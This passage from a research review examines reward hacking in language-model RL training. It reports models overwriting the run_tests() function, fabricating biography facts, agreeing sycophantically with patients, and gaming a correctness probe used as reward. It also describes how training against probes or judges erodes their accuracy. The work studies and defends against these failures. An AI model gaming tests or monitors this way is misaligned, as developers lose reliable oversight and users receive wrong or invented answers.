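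The probe therefore did better than the judge, but its exact layer mattered little, since probes at several other layers also performed well. The judge was a small model that answered without reasoning, and the team thinks a more expensive one would have been more accurate.

Three seeds are also very few when most runs end either with almost no hacking or with a hack rate of 40 to 60 per cent. When the team flipped a tenth of the true labels at random, the penalty runs had an average hack rate of 15 per cent, probably because one run hacked about 45 per cent of the time and the others hardly at all. The probe did better than this more accurate monitor, but the difference between zero and one hacking runs out of three could easily be due to chance.

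### How large a penalty has to be

A simple calculation shows why a fairly accurate monitor can fail. Suppose that a monitor is right with probability $a$, that its errors are random, and that the penalty is 3 points. A hack that compiles and passes its own tests earns 3.5 points, or 0.5 if the monitor catches it. An honest attempt solves the problem with probability $p$. The average rewards are

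$$\text{hack: } 0.5+3(1-a), \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5+3p-3(1-a),$$

so honesty pays better only if $p > 2(1-a)$. With a 90 per cent accurate monitor, the model has to solve more than 20 per cent of its attempts. That was its average on the training problems at the start, which means that on many harder problems hacking was still the better bet.

Raising the penalty to 4 points makes honesty the better-rewarded choice at any solve rate, but it also takes more points from each honest answer that the monitor flags by mistake. In later experiments, the team tried a penalty proportional to a probe's score, capped at twice the reward for passing. In 40 per cent of those runs, the model ended up giving wrong answers almost every time.

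Easier problems also help, because they raise $p$. They reduce hacking even without a monitor, since honest successes in a GRPO group reduce a hack's advantage. On problems the model could initially solve 49 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of unmonitored runs learned to hack, compared with all unmonitored runs on problems it could initially solve 20 per cent of the time.

### Longer runs and two other hacks

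The team extended the benchmark in two workshop papers in 2026. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* added a medical task that rewards sycophancy, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* added biography writing. In a full version of the biography paper, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used ten seeds per setting and trained the coding models for 400 steps instead of 200.

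The coding results were much less favourable to probes this time. The earlier probe was trained on examples of hacks on LeetCode problems, including overwritten tests. The new one was trained on general examples of deception, which a developer who didn't know about the loophole might have to use. The new judge, Qwen3-235B, received a description of the evaluation but not of the loophole. When used as penalties, neither the probe nor the judge prevented hacking in most runs. The models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems honestly than they had before training, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

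A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs suppressed hacking, even with seven new seeds. But according to the paper's appendix, that test used an easier set of problems that overlapped with the probe's training data. The good results for probes on this task therefore depended on having examples of the hack, and a developer with such examples can usually repair the tests.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were 70 or 90 per cent accurate did at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher measured accuracy. Four language-model judges scored similarly before training, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 per cent of problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained with Qwen3-235B.

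In the medical task, each patient's question ended with a suggested diagnosis that was wrong half the time. An answer earned 1 point if it agreed with a physician's answer and 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient. A penalty based on a sycophancy probe made no difference at first, while one based on a judge helped somewhat. The team then lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, switched the probe to screening and chose a stronger judge. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, which brought both to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe version lost 1.2 points of medical accuracy, while the judge version lost none.

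This probe was imprecise. At its new threshold, it flagged 75 per cent of the sycophantic answers in the test data and 48 per cent of the others. Screening with such a probe keeps a quarter of the hacks and about half of the honest answers, so it roughly halves the ratio of hacks to honest answers in the training data. That was apparently enough when combined with the easier questions.

In the biography task, the reward combined the number of checkable claims, the share of them that a Wikipedia extract supported, and the quality of the writing. Doubling the weight on the number of claims created a loophole, which the models exploited by inventing facts. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

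| Model | Number of claims | Share supported | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| No loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The judge cut the hack rate by 86.2 points here, while the probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68 per cent of hacks in advance but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged in training. Even with the judge, the models made fewer supported claims than those trained without the loophole. The hacking model also had a higher total score than the model trained with the judge, 1.46 against 1.25 with equal weights, so a developer choosing by total score alone would have picked the hacking model.

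The earlier workshop abstract for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed that reward hacking fell from 70–100 per cent to zero. The full paper claims only that some interventions returned it to its level before training. Wong and colleagues also conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

Neither probes nor judges are consistently better. The probe did better on LeetCode when its training data included the hack, the two were nearly equal on the medical task, and the judge did much better on biographies. In Wu and Tang's experiments, a penalty based on the shortcut direction left Phi-4-mini with a lower hack rate than a penalty based on a judge.

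The best layer for the probe also differed between tasks, although the model was always Qwen3-4B. Of the five layers the team tried, layer 22 worked best for coding, layer 27 for the medical task and layer 18 for biographies. Each probe had different training data, so this doesn't show that the hacks sit at different depths.

### Asking for the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, developers request the hack in the training prompt and later remove the request, leaving both the reward and the loophole in place. The idea is that the model learns to hack when asked to, rather than in general.

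The LeetCode benchmark tested several such prompts. One told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests, another presented the task as a search for flaws in the training environment, and some versions also explained the loophole. Once the prompt was removed, some models rarely hacked, while others hacked almost every time. The prompt that gave passing the tests as the only goal and explained the loophole protected best against hacking, but the models trained with it lost the most coding ability.

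*Countdown-Code* (2026) had much better results on a number puzzle with an editable test file. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly 100 per cent of training attempts with a prompt that described the loophole, but almost never hacked without that prompt.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so the difference may have many causes. One may be how clearly the prompt describes the exploit, since explaining the loophole also helped on LeetCode. The loss of coding ability may have the same cause as in gradient routing, where constant hacking left few honest solutions to reinforce. Inoculation doesn't require knowing where the hack sits in the model, but the most effective prompts, like repairs to the environment, require knowing what the hack is.

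### Fixes that ignore the inside of the model

The LeetCode loophole exists because the model's code runs after the environment defines `run_tests()`, so it can replace that function. Defining the function after the model's code runs, or running the tests where that code can't reach them, would close the loophole. Models trained without the loophole hacked in about 0 per cent of answers to new problems, even though the team reopened it for testing. No monitor in the benchmark achieved a lower rate. A repaired environment also doesn't penalise honest answers by mistake, but developers can repair only the loopholes that someone has found.

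A more general fix is a KL penalty on the whole response, which makes training maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its starting version. An answer that the starting model would almost never have written, such as an unusual exploit, has to earn enough reward to make up for the penalty. The same applies to a good answer that the starting model would rarely have written. The full LeetCode study included a weak KL penalty in its training, with $\beta = 0.001$, and the models still learned to hack. (A KL penalty on the prompt alone, from *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, leaves the response free.)

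Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose restricting how training moves through the space of possible weights instead of how far the model moves from its starting point. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the weights would lose much of the reward, and that the proxy is more accurate where the reward is flatter. With $J(\theta)$ for the average proxy reward, their method maximises

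$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The gradient is zero at the very top of any peak, whether sharp or flat. The penalty works on the way up, because training has to cross steep slopes to reach a sharp peak. Computing the effect of the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, so the method estimates it from two gradients. With $g(\theta)=\nabla J(\theta)$ and a small step $\varepsilon$,

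$$\tfrac12\nabla\lVert g(\theta)\rVert^2 \approx \frac{g(\theta+\varepsilon g(\theta))-g(\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This raised the time for one update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in the mathematics experiments, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

They trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a program that compared the final answer with the correct one or from a small language model that judged the response. The table gives the models' true accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds for the smaller model.

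| Training | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, the larger model learned to get high scores from the judge but almost stopped solving problems. The KL penalty prevented most of that damage, but it also limited the smaller model's improvement when the reward was reliable. Gradient regularisation had the best result in every column.

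Gradient regularisation did not do as well in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, where the model still copied the answer from the problem ID and solved nothing without it. The shape of the reward might explain the difference. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a wrong solution that lies on a flat part of the proxy reward. Copying a number is probably such a solution, because small changes to the rest of the answer don't affect the reward. Overwriting `run_tests()` may be another, since `pass`, `return` and any number of print statements all earn the full reward. None of these studies tested gradient regularisation on that hack.

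### A correctness probe as the reward

A developer could use a probe to reward good answers instead of using it to detect hacks. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic puzzles. Their paper, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, is a project report for a Stanford course, and the training experiments appear to be single runs.

A probe trained on the model's activations at the end of its reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUC of about 0.98. When the model wrote 16 answers to each puzzle and the probe picked one, accuracy rose from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent. But steering along the probe's direction affected accuracy no more than steering along random directions, so the experiment gave no sign that the model used that direction.

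They then made the probe's score the only reward. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while true accuracy fell from 57 to 32 per cent. The model had learned to score well on the probe without solving the puzzles, which is reward hacking with an internal proxy.

More limited uses of the probe did not cause such a collapse. In one design, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the verdict of an exact checker, so that a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. In another, the probe chose which four of eight attempts would contribute to the update, and the checker supplied their rewards. Accuracy on the model's first answer was 61.1 per cent in the first design and 59.8 per cent in the second, compared with 58.3 per cent in ordinary training. Neither gain was significant when they counted one attempt per problem. They also suggest using the probe to estimate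 the average reward that the algorithm subtracts from each attempt's reward. In theory this doesn't change what the training rewards, but they did not test it.

Both tested designs kept the exact checker, so the results don't show that a probe is safe to train on when no checker is available, which is when a developer would most want a probe.

### Four uses of a known location

Training a model against an internal monitor can make that monitor less reliable. How much this matters depends on what a developer does after finding where reward hacking sits inside the model.

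*Observing* carries the least risk. If the developer only records a probe's score, or uses it to raise an alarm or choose among finished answers, training doesn't reward the model for a particular score. The risk returns if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the alarm stops, because that also selects models by their scores.

A developer can filter a fixed set of answers once, as Wang and colleagues did with gradient fingerprints, or screen rollouts throughout reinforcement learning. Repeated screening gives the model many more chances to learn from hacks that the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend using probes to screen rollouts rather than to penalize them. The probes remained more reliable when used for screening, though some models still learned to hack.

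*Penalising* is the riskiest of the four because the monitor's output becomes part of the reward. Replacing the probe with a language-model judge doesn't remove the risk. In three training runs against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. Developers therefore need a different kind of evidence, such as hidden tests, to check the result.

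*Editing* a finished model puts no training pressure on a monitor, as long as training doesn't continue afterwards. Of the four uses, only editing needs a region the hack depends on. The others need only a region where someone can read the hack, and many layers may work equally well for that. The main risks of an edit are that it removes too little of the hack or damages other abilities.

In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the ordinary fix of training on complete tests reduced hacking from about 40 to 6 per cent, but it required those tests and further training. Removing three directions reduced hacking less, by 26 points. An edit makes most sense for someone who has neither complete tests nor the means to train the model further, such as a company that has downloaded an open model and can't repair the environment where the model learned to hack.
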